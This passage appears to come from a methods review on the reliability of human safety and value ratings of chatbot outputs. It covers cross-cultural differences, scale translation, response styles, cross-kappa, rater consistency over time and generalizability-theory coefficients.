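There is much less evidence on whether the differences between models' ratings vary by culture. DICES can't measure this because it covers only one chatbot, and neither can the datasets of human-written text. CulturalFrames includes four image generators, and PRISM includes 21 language models. Saakyan and colleagues account for which model produced an answer, but they assume that the differences between models are the same in every cultural zone.

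In the PRISM safety ratings, differences between the companies that made the models accounted for about 3% of the variance, and differences between models from the same company accounted for almost none. Because the models differed so little, even a small shift in their ratings could change their order.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It compares the answers of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek to European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. It scores how closely each person's answers matched each model's on a scale from 0 to 1.

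Swedes matched the models best on average and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09. The pattern across countries was similar for all ten models. If agreement on survey questions predicted how people rate a chatbot, Bulgarians would score every model lower than Swedes would but rank the models in much the same order, so c would be large and mc small.

That condition is very uncertain, because nobody in the study rated an AI's answer. The similarity between countries' rankings may also reflect the similarity between models that Zhang and colleagues found. If every model gives secular answers, a person who wants traditional ones has little reason to prefer one model to another. A model built for traditional users might do well in one country and badly in another. Evaluators who had seen a small mc among today's models would not expect that difference.

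Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance in how closely people matched a model, far more than in the safety datasets. One reason is that each score averages over dozens of questions, which removes much of the noise in single answers. The share explained by country fell sharply for most models when Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about basic personal values. They suggest that the broader set, which includes opinions on political and social issues, may reflect a country's politics and media as much as its people's values. The choice of prompts could matter in the same way, since raters from two countries may share abstract values and still disagree about an answer on immigration.

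### Country as a stand-in for culture

None of the eight safety datasets records which culture raters think they belong to, so researchers rely on geography. Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have absorbed local norms. They also trusted nationality less than country of birth. In DIVE, zones predicted safety ratings when they were based on country of birth but not when they were based on nationality.

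Grouping countries can also hide differences between them. In CREHate, Singapore and South Africa fall into the same zone, West & South Asia, and raters from that zone did not differ significantly from those in the US, the UK and Australia. A difference appeared when the two countries were separated by value quadrant. Singaporeans flagged more posts than US, UK and Australian raters did, while South Africans flagged about as many. The World Values Survey also does not cover every country, so Saakyan and colleagues had to leave out PRISM participants born in Sri Lanka, Cuba and Sudan, among others.

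It is also unclear whether differences in values explain why ratings differ between zones. If they do, a country's position on the two axes should predict ratings about as well as its zone does. This was true in DIVE and Severity. In PRISM, zone improved the predictions but position on the axes did not, which suggests that something other than values distinguishes the zones there. Translation, rating-scale habits and recruitment methods can all produce differences between countries that are unrelated to values.

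Scholars also disagree about whether nations are the right unit for comparing values. According to Wightman and colleagues, one side points out that values vary much more within countries than between them, while the other argues that nations shape people's values more strongly than demographic groups or world religions do. Wightman and colleagues found some support for the second side. When they reweighted the European samples so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes, education levels and religions, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

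Even so, a country's average can hide cultural divisions within it. The 34-point gap over the lynching conversation was between Black and White Americans, whom an analysis by country would have grouped as one culture.

The make-up of a panel can change which country looks stricter. In D3CODE, women rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points less offensive than men did in the Confucian zone. Among raters aged 18 to 30, men in the Confucian zone were slightly harsher than men in English-speaking countries, though the difference could be due to chance. Women in the Confucian zone were 0.38 points more lenient than women in English-speaking countries in the same age group.

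## Telling a difference in values from a difference in language, scale use or recruitment

If raters in Japan call fewer of a chatbot's answers "good" than raters in the US do, the two groups may have different values, or the Japanese word for "good" may be stronger. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites an earlier study in which people scored the strength of such labels. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while the Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. By that measure, an answer has to be better to count as "good" in Japanese than as "very good" in English.

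### The words on the scale

Small changes in translation can have large effects. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, studied the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in more than 40 countries. The English scale has five steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and "agree" is the second. In some countries, the translation turned "agree" into something like "somewhat agree", so people who simply agreed had no obvious choice except the top of the scale.

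In 2002, people chose one of the two ends of the scale for about 25% of their answers in countries with a close translation, and about 49% in countries whose translation added a word. Over five surveys, this difference in wording accounted for 28% to 67% of the variance between countries in extreme answers. Nobody assigned the translations at random, so the countries that added a word may have differed in other ways too.

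Wording can also vary within a country. In 2004, the Swiss questionnaire offered "agree" in German but "rather in agreement" in French. If French speakers had used the end of the scale more often, a researcher could easily have mistaken this for a cultural difference. Any safety scale with labelled steps, such as "somewhat harmful", carries the same risk.

### Habits in using a scale

A response style is a tendency to use a scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people favour the ends, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. These habits differ between countries. According to the research that Harzing and colleagues review, extreme answers are more common in Latin America and answers near the middle are more common in East Asia.

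Such habits can create a gap in average ratings between countries whose raters hold the same opinions. Suppose that in each of two countries, 80% of raters think a response is safe and 20% think it is unsafe. On a scale where 5 is completely safe, the average is 3.6 in a country where raters answer only 4 or 2, and 4.2 in one where they answer only 5 or 1. For a response that 80% consider unsafe, the gap reverses, with averages of 2.4 and 1.8. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each country therefore can't remove the effect.

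Yes-or-no questions avoid differences in how people use the ends of a rating scale, but a tendency to agree can still affect the answers. The DICES raters were asked whether they perceived a reply "to be unsafe overall", so anyone inclined to say yes would have flagged more replies. This could explain part of the gap between India and the US. Asking half the raters whether the reply was safe, instead of unsafe, would test this.

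Harzing and colleagues tried two remedies with students in 16 countries. The first was a longer scale. On a five-point scale, students chose the midpoint for 21% of their answers and an endpoint for 28%. On a seven-point scale, another group chose the midpoint for 13% and an endpoint for 23%. Differences between countries, measured by the F statistic, were 69% smaller on the longer scale for midpoint answers and 43% smaller for extreme ones. They were only 28% smaller for agreement, since a longer scale does little to stop people agreeing.

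The other remedy was ranking, which removes these habits because everyone has to put something first. When students ranked solutions to management problems, the US results were closest to those of Ireland and Canada. When they rated how important different features of a job were, the US results were closest to Malaysia's, which Harzing and colleagues attributed to response styles. The two tasks covered different topics, so the contrast is not conclusive. Ranking also has a drawback for safety work, because a rater who ranks four answers can't say that all four are unsafe.

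Researchers can also adjust the scores afterwards, for instance by measuring each answer against the person's own average. But a country's high average may reflect strong opinions, which the adjustment would also remove. Response styles may themselves be part of a culture. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, found that on agree-disagree scales, people who saw themselves as similar to others agreed the most.

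Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied whether demographic groups used the scale differently when rating the safety of AI-generated images. They measured how strongly a higher score from each group predicted that trained raters had called the image unsafe. The link was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters, although these groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did. When the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead, the link was weakest for Black raters. So a group can appear to use the scale poorly just because its idea of harm differs from the reference raters' idea.

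### Who gets recruited

Online raters are rarely representative of their country, and the pools in two countries can be unrepresentative in different ways. Response styles also vary with age and education. In World Values Survey data, *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008) found more extreme answers and more agreement among older and less educated people. If a platform attracts graduates in one country and a broader public in another, the two pools may therefore score differently even if the countries have the same values. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found that extreme answers were also more common when there was background noise or a third person in the room.

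Some evaluations recruit raters differently in different countries, which makes differences in their ratings harder to interpret. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025), a study of AI-generated images of ten countries' buildings, clothes and food, hired three raters per country. It recruited those in Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Ethiopia, South Korea and Indonesia through colleges, and those in China, Spain, Mexico, the US and the UK through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. If Ethiopian raters score images more harshly than British ones, the reason could be nationality or a difference in how college recruits and Prolific workers judge images.

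### Agreement between pools and inside them

Comparing averages can't show whether two pools object to the same items. For that, Wong and colleagues developed cross-replication reliability, which compares agreement between pools with agreement inside them. Its main statistic, cross-kappa, works like kappa but always pairs a rater from one pool with a rater from the other:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

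Here $d_o$ is how often the two disagree about the same item, averaged over all such pairs, and $d_e$ is how often they would disagree if each rating came from an item picked at random.

Raters who disagree with their own colleagues will also disagree with outsiders, so a low cross-kappa is hard to interpret by itself. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two pools' own reliabilities:

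$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X \, \kappa_Y}}$$

A normalized value near 1 means that raters from different pools agree about as much as raters from the same pool. The value approximates the correlation between the two pools' average ratings of the items, after removing the noise from having few raters.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest marked which of 30 emotions each face showed, or marked "unsure". They completed about 127,000 ratings of 38,499 videos, with at most two raters per city for each video. Counting each of the 31 labels separately gives the dataset almost 4 million judgments. Judging faces differs from judging AI output, so the results illustrate the method better than they predict disagreement about safety.

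| | Sadness | Contentment | Awe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools compared | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest |
| Agreement inside the first pool | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Agreement inside the second pool | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Agreement between pools (cross-kappa) | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Normalized cross-kappa | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.69 |

For sadness, raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed with each other almost as well as with people in their own city. Agreement between the cities was 0.47, which is 0.91 times the geometric mean of the agreement within each city (√(0.51 × 0.52) ≈ 0.515).

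For contentment, raters in the two cities agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Carelessness can't explain this, because the raters within each city agreed reasonably well. A researcher who had collected labels only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and had no reason to suspect a problem. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), which uses the same method, also treats agreement between pools that is far lower than agreement within them as a warning that results may not hold for other raters.

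The ratings for awe show why cross-kappa needs to be normalized for agreement within each city. A cross-kappa of 0.08 looks very low, but raters within each city hardly agreed with one another either. The normalized figure can be misleading when agreement within a city is close to zero. For shame, agreement within Mexico City was only 0.02, which pushed the normalized figure between Mexico City and Budapest to 2.15, although it should not exceed 1.

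The method also detects little of the difference in severity between pools. If one pool scored every item 0.4 points lower than another, and the ratings in each pool had a standard deviation of 1, normalized cross-kappa would still be 0.93. In generalizability theory terms, it mostly reflects ic (items that bother only one culture) and largely misses c (cultures that score everything lower).

### Why Kuala Lumpur may not stand for Malaysia

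The Kuala Lumpur pool was the unusual one on contentment, since Mexico City and Budapest had a normalized cross-kappa of 0.85 for that label. This may not mean that Malaysians see contentment differently, because the Kuala Lumpur raters also agreed with one another more than raters in either other city did on all 31 labels. For contemplation, kappa was 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City.

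A shared culture might make people agree about some emotions, but it seems an unlikely reason for higher agreement on every label, including "unsure". Shared training or raters who conferred would explain it more easily. Wong and colleagues themselves warn that unusually high agreement in a crowd can be a sign of collusion or oversimplified guidelines. Kuala Lumpur also differed sharply from the other cities on contemplation, "neutral" and "unsure", labels someone might choose for a calm face. A local rule for labelling calm faces could therefore have caused much of the gap.

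Raters in all three cities used the same platform and form, but their average pay was $12 an hour in Mexico City, $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest. The pools also rated different numbers of videos, from 13,422 in Kuala Lumpur to 27,666 in Budapest, so the figures for agreement within each pool are based partly on different videos. Wong and colleagues do not say which language the raters saw the labels in, and words like "contentment" are hard to translate exactly.

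The researchers left a fourth, international pool out of their main analysis because it had used another platform and slightly different answer options, according to the description in Gitstar Ranking's *replication dataset*.

### Checking the language

In back-translation, one person translates the questions, a second person separately translates them back, and researchers compare the result with the original. Harzing and colleagues did this for the first of their two surveys, and discussions between the two translators usually led to changes. The method should catch an "agree" that comes back as "somewhat agree", but it would miss that the Japanese word for "good" is stronger than the English one, because it still comes back as "good".

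Bilingual raters can reveal whether wording is stronger in one language than in another. If they are randomly assigned a language version, any systematic difference between the versions must come from the language. Harzing and colleagues randomly gave students in each country a questionnaire in English or in their own language. On five-point scales, differences between countries were 46% smaller when students answered in English. An evaluation that has everyone rate in English may therefore make cultures look more alike than they are.

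But this test does not show which version is closer to people's real opinions. Students answering in English may shift towards what they think English speakers would say, a possibility that *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* examines in 14 countries. They may also avoid strong answers because they feel less sure of the language. Bilingual people also tend to be better educated than their compatriots, so they may not represent raters who speak only one language.

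### Checking standards and scale use

People also judge by what is normal where they live. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* points out that an economy a Yemeni considers moderate might look like destitution to a Kuwaiti. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced anchoring vignettes to deal with this. Respondents rate themselves and a few invented people, who are described the same way in every country. If respondents in one country rate the invented people higher, they are probably applying a lower standard, and researchers can adjust their self-ratings to correct for it.

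Adjusting for differences in scale use can reverse a result. Harvard's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* describes a comparison in which Chinese respondents reported more influence over their government than Mexican respondents did. After the adjustment, the Mexican respondents ranked higher, because the Chinese respondents had a lower standard for what counts as influence.

Vignettes can also measure response styles. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) asked why people in poorer countries with lower life expectancy describe themselves as more conscientious. They had 2,965 students rate themselves and 30 invented people. An earlier analysis of the same data had found little evidence that students in different countries applied different standards. But the students differed in how readily they used the ends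 of the scale, and correcting for this changed the ranking of countries.

Anchoring vignettes are harder to use for values because the method assumes that everyone sees the same thing in a vignette and differs only in how they score it. If the vignette is a chatbot's joke about a king, Thai raters may score it worse than Brazilians do because they find it worse, and the correction would then erase the difference the evaluation was meant to measure. The vignettes would have to be cases on which cultures agree, such as a chatbot helping someone poison a child. Researchers have checked corrected self-reports of eyesight against an eye chart, but no comparable test exists for harm.

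### Checking the items

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying attitude have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper on using human tests to evaluate AI, gives the formal definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here X is the answer, ξ the attitude, g the group, and F the distribution of answers. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that a given change in attitude shifts ratings by the same amount in every group. One group may still rate everything lower, so metric invariance is not enough for comparing countries' averages.

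Invariance tests can show that a set of questions is not comparable between countries, but *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) notes that they usually can't identify the questions at fault. Analysts look for those questions by testing for differential item functioning, which means matching people from two groups on their overall level and checking whether the groups still answer a particular item differently. For example, Indian and American raters who are equally strict overall might still differ on jokes about religion. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this as an interaction between item and group, which ic measures across all items.

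*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) applied such tests to 30 physics questions that 4,750 students in the US and 1,016 in South Africa answered. With samples that large, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the researchers also rated each gap as negligible, moderate or high. They based the ratings on success rates, which also depend on how much physics each group knew.

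In a physics test, an item that favours one country is normally faulty. In a safety evaluation, an item that offends people in only one country may be badly translated, or it may reflect a real difference in values, which the evaluation is meant to detect. The statistics are the same in both cases, so someone who knows both languages has to read the item. The statistical tests used to flag such items also miss any shift that affects all items equally, because they match people on their overall level, which removes the shift.

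Analysts can still check whether their conclusion depends on the suspect items. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compared political attitudes in 155 countries using 1,378 questions. The researchers flagged a question in a region if people's answers to it hardly matched their general position, or ran against it. They then repeated the analysis under two different exclusions, and the most divisive issue stayed the same in 143 of 154 countries under one and in 122 under the other. Evaluators of AI models could similarly check whether their ranking of the models stays the same without the items on which cultures differ most.

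### A second pool from the same country

With only one pool of judges per country, no statistic can separate a difference between countries from a difference between pools. The simplest solution is to recruit a second pool in at least one country, preferably through another platform and with separate training. If a second pool in Kuala Lumpur labelled contentment as the first one did, the cause of the difference from Mexico City would probably be local, such as language or culture. If it agreed with Mexico City, researchers would have reason to suspect the first pool's recruitment or training.

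The same logic would work for safety ratings. Suppose normalized cross-kappa were 0.6 between an Indian and an American pool. If two Indian pools also reached only 0.6, there would be little reason to attribute the disagreement to nationality. If the two Indian pools reached 0.9, nationality or something closely tied to it would be a much better explanation.

Harzing and colleagues' two surveys come close to this design because they covered undergraduates in each country and, a few years later, MBA students. Countries' response styles were generally consistent across the two groups, so they weren't specific to one set of students. But both groups studied business, so comparing them can't rule out causes they share. Mõttus and colleagues varied more within one country, using independently translated questionnaires for their samples in Beijing and Changchun. A gap between those samples gives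 an idea of how much sampling and translation can matter when nationality is the same.

Two pools of raters that share a language will also share its translation problems, so it helps to ask raters for their reasons. Mishra and colleagues recommend this kind of qualitative work because statistics like theirs can't explain why groups differ. A rater who marks a joke about a king as harmful might say that it insults the monarchy, or their answer might show that they misread a mistranslated word.

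## Whether raters give the same verdict later

Suppose most raters call a chatbot's joke harmful in March, but most find it acceptable when the developer repeats the evaluation in April. If the same people rated it both times, some may have answered differently for no lasting reason. They may also have drifted, meaning that practice or fatigue has changed how they judge. If the developer hired new people in April, the two groups may judge differently. Generalizability theory treats all of these as differences between occasions, but they need different remedies.

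Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a model's average score, but they can reverse the verdict on a single response. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of calling a response unsafe on any given day, a second vote would reverse the majority verdict 43% of the time. With 101 such raters, it would do so about 4% of the time.

If raters see all of model A's answers before model B's, drift in their standards can bias the comparison, because a rater who grows stricter will judge B more harshly. Showing the answers in random order prevents this. If a news story affects all raters at once, adding raters or randomizing the order won't help, and the developer has to collect ratings at another time.

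### What one round can't show

As the invented evaluation illustrated, a single round of ratings can't separate a lasting difference between models from a preference raters held only that day. If model A leads by 0.3 points, 0.2 of that could come from that week's news, and only a second round would reveal this effect.

Splitting the data from one round doesn't show whether raters would give the same verdict later. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 from repeatedly splitting its ratings into random halves. These figures show that the benchmark has plenty of ratings. But both halves were collected in the same period, so anything peculiar to that period affects both and makes them look more alike.

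### Asking the same people again

There is little direct evidence on how steady people's preferences between chatbot answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. (A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change.)

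Judgments of offence are similarly inconsistent over time. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people in the US labelled 50 texts as offensive or not, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier label 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

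Every participant's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5% over this and three other tasks, so a few careless people can't explain the result. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found almost the same average, 74.5%, for hate speech over a similar interval.

Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same verdict later. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 publications in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. In most of those that gave enough detail to tell, annotators had relabelled the items within a single session.

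Such short intervals can make people look more consistent than they are, because they may remember their first answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of the pairs again in the same round, after at least 12 other items and with the two answers swapped. Of the 24 repeated scores on each measure, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none changed by more than a point.

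Different people agreed much less about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. They may have had steady but differing ideas of what makes two answers mean the same, or they may have remembered their earlier scores. Repeating the pairs a few weeks later would help distinguish these explanations.

Abercrombie and colleagues review two earlier studies that varied how long raters waited before judging the same items again. Consistency declined steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month in one study, and from minutes to days in the other.

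Most evidence over longer periods comes from studies of one person. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored the same AI-generated images six months apart. Weighted kappa was 0.54, and most changes were of one step. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed them. One expert's work on ancient myths is weak evidence about safety raters, but it shows that expertise doesn't guarantee consistency.

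### Moral choices on repetition

Moral judgments might be steadier, since people expect one another to have lasting moral views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should do it, and asked again about a week later with the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of participants changed their score on a dilemma, and 14% switched between "should" and "should not", with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

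A third round gave little evidence that people had changed their minds for good reasons. Those who had crossed the midpoint once were more likely to cross it again, whereas a reasoned change should usually last. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

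People departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed about a case, and 10% to 14% of the time in contested cases. In one contested case, where choices split 53% to 47%, people chose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years and had no elderly dependent.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to years of life, waiting time and the other details. They found that choices were less stable the closer the two patients came to a tie by the participant's own weights. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability.

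AI developers should expect the same problem with borderline responses. Clear cases need few repeat ratings, but they reveal little about where a person separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

### A ceiling on agreement with others

People who don't agree with themselves can't be expected to agree more with others. Suppose a person has a probability p of calling a particular response unsafe each time they are asked, and their answers are otherwise independent. Two of their own answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over many people, this exceeds the agreement between different people by twice the variance of p:

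$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

A variance can't be negative, so on average agreement between people can't be higher than self-agreement. The two are equal when everyone has the same p, and all the disagreement then comes from people wavering. An individual can still agree more with someone else than with themselves. Someone with a p of 0.6 agrees with themselves 52% of the time, but 58% of the time with a steadier person whose p is 0.9. Average agreement between people can also exceed self-agreement when something influences everyone in one round only, such as a news story that pushes them all towards "unsafe".

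In the offence task, when the same person labelled an item twice, the two labels differed 25.6% of the time. Labels from two different people differed 31.7% of the time, so about four-fifths of the disagreement between people is what one would expect from a single person answering twice.

In the second study's contested kidney cases, the published averages imply that two answers from the same person to the same case differed about a fifth of the time. Answers from two different people differed 40% to 50% of the time, so more than half of that disagreement reflected lasting differences between people.

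Boerstler and colleagues' own comparison shows a smaller gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others. They trained statistical models to predict each participant's choices. Two models of the same person, each trained on a different session, made the same prediction in 80% of possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people. But the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models. Even for an artificial decision-maker with fixed rules, models from different sessions matched in only 89% of cases. The comparison therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

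Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by comparing agreement between raters with each rater's consistency over time. Disagreement between consistent raters would suggest differing perspectives, while disagreement between inconsistent raters would suggest an ambiguous item or poor work. To test this, two specialists classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not predict either kind of agreement. The specialists also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offence items. Repeated ratings can therefore show how much disagreement lasts, but the reason for it is harder to establish.

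### Practice and drift

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, looked for changes in annotators over a month of work. They had 25 people identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues about influencing teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 in the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again. *IMPACTeen* (2026), which describes a dataset with the same design, adds that annotators lost access to their earlier labels before they labelled those 30 again.

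The annotators kept about 65% of their original labels. Agreement between a person's two attempts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44, compared with 0.32 between different people at the start and 0.33 at the end. The total number of labels hardly changed, but the annotators chose the technique "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often. Random changes of mind would not normally produce such large shifts in one direction.

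The annotators also worked faster and felt more certain. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, especially among the psychologists and communication experts, whose agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.41. They may be right, but there was no answer key, and the whole group became more confident without agreeing much more.

AI models trained on the later labels predicted the main batch's labels slightly better. However, the same people had labelled that batch after a calibration session that followed the first 30 dialogues. The later labels may fit better only because both sets reflect habits the raters picked up in that session.

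Whatever the cause, an evaluator who collected ratings of model A in the first week and model B in the fourth could have mistaken this drift for a difference between the models.

### Running the whole task again

A developer usually cares more about whether a new round of ratings would give the same result than about whether each rater is consistent. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* compares repeated rounds for nine datasets, none of which measures safety or values. In five of them, raters judged which events, people, places or organisations were relevant to a news video.

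| Task | Rounds | Interval | Alpha within rounds | Stability between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to news videos (five datasets) | 3 | At least 3 months | 0.25 to 0.44 | High |
| Emotions in faces | 4 | Not given | 0.13 to 0.50 | Low |
| Problems in product reviews | 5 | 1 week | 0.20 to 0.41 | High |
| Topics of crisis tweets | 5 | 1 week | 0.59 to 0.72 | High |
| Similarity of word pairs | 3 | About 20 years after the first round | 0.50 to 0.59 | Medium to high |

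The faces task compared pools of raters from different places, so its low stability isn't evidence of change over time. The reviews and tweets had new raters each week, but at least 68 of them judged each item, so chance was unlikely to change the majority's answer.

The news videos are a more demanding test because each had only 15 raters. In the largest of the five datasets, alpha was about 0.42 within a round, which implies that the averages of two groups of 15 raters working at the same time would correlate at about 0.92. The actual correlation between rounds at least three months apart was 0.90, so the delay added almost no error, although some raters may have taken part in more than one round, which could have raised the correlation. The average rating can therefore be very stable even when agreement between individual raters is low.

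Ratings of the word pairs did change. By the same calculation, the first two rounds should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.87. The two later rounds, which used the same platform, correlated at 0.95. The move to a new platform may explain part of the difference, but some changes look like the effect of time. People in the first round rated "Arafat" and "peace" as fairly similar, and also "Maradona" and "football", but both pairs scored very low two decades later.

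Moral norms can shift too. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that movements such as #MeToo and Black Lives Matter could change how a whole population labels a text. Random changes of mind roughly cancel out in the average, while a change in norms moves many people the same way. A low correlation after ten years may therefore mean that the raters were reliable both times and that opinion has changed.

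Old safety scores are a poor benchmark for new models because raters' standards can change. If a new model scores lower than its predecessor did five years earlier, its answers may be worse or raters may have become stricter. Having the new raters also score some of the old model's answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Stability in different cultures

Nobody appears to have tested whether raters of AI output are more consistent over time in some cultures than in others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were 95% UK nationals, Boerstler and colleagues' were mostly in the US, and the offence study recruited only in the US. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran examined the influence of a second language, which is related to culture but distinct from it.

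If raters in one country changed their answers more often, perhaps because a poor translation made the question hard to follow, agreement between countries would fall even if their values were identical. Normalized cross-kappa would largely correct for this because it divides by the agreement within each country's pool of raters. But it would not show whether raters in the pool with lower agreement held a wide range of settled opinions or had few settled opinions.

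Events can also affect one country and not another. If Indian raters work during a week of religious violence and American raters during a quiet one, the Indian raters may flag more answers about religion than they normally would. A researcher with one round of data would probably attribute the gap to culture. A second round in both countries some months later would show whether the gap lasts.

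## When disagreement counts as error

Suppose Thai raters dislike a chatbot's joke about a king and Brazilian raters don't mind it. This disagreement is a source of error for a developer who wants one score for users everywhere, because the score depends on which countries the raters came from. But the Thai raters' dislike is what the evaluation should measure if the developer wants to know how the chatbot does in Thailand.

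In generalizability theory, the evaluator chooses which variation counts as error, and the reliability figure changes with that choice. In Brennan's essay example, the coefficient is 0.74 for an investigator who treats the three essay topics as a sample of many possible topics, and 0.88 for one who would set the same three topics every time. Both use the same data, but the second investigator can't say how well anyone would write on a fourth topic.

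### Three verdicts from the same ratings

This example uses the same components as the invented evaluation, but with 100 prompts, five cultures, ten raters per culture and one day of rating.

If the verdict is meant to cover all cultures, the five cultures are a sample and culture is a random facet. Five other cultures might have ranked the models differently, so the model-by-culture variance component (mc, 0.02) adds 0.02/5 = 0.004 to the error variance.

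If the verdict covers only the average of those five cultures, culture is a fixed facet. Anyone repeating the evaluation would recruit from the same five, so the choice of cultures can't add error. The 0.004 now counts as part of the real differences between models.

If the evaluator wants a separate verdict for each culture, each measurement is of a model as judged in one culture, such as India, and none of mc counts as error. But each verdict then rests on ten raters instead of 50.

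| Verdict | Culture is | Real differences between models | Relative error | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cultures, sampled by five | A random facet | 0.100 | 0.0173 | 0.85 |
| The five named cultures | A fixed facet | 0.104 | 0.0133 | 0.89 |
| One culture alone | Part of what is measured | 0.120 | 0.0183 | 0.87 |

The coefficients are similar, but they support different claims. The 0.85 is roughly the correlation to expect between the original model scores and those from a repeat in five other cultures, with new prompts and raters on another day. The 0.89 applies only if the repeat uses the same five cultures. The 0.87 is for an evaluation in one culture, and applies only if the repeat uses that culture too. If an evaluator used one culture's ratings to judge the models for all cultures, the coefficient would be 0.72.

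When scores are judged against a pass mark, the dependability coefficients are 0.72, 0.77 and 0.68. The verdict on one culture is now the least reliable, because differences in how severely raters score average out less across ten raters than across 50.

The figure for all cultures also requires the strongest assumption, because it treats culture as a random facet. That is valid only if the five cultures sampled are exchangeable, in Shavelson and Webb's sense, with those left out. If the five countries are the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, it is hard to argue that they are exchangeable with Nigeria or Indonesia. An evaluator who can't defend exchangeability should report the 0.89 and name the countries.

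A reliable average can still hide a bad result in one culture. A model that scores 4.5 in four cultures and 2.5 in the fifth averages 4.1, which puts it ahead of a model that scores 4.0 everywhere. Shavelson and Webb discuss a similar problem in a study that averaged observations of teachers over reading and maths lessons. The average might suit a school principal who wants to know how someone teaches in general, but teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects. They suggest reporting results both separately and combined, which for an AI evaluation would mean a score for each culture as well as the average.

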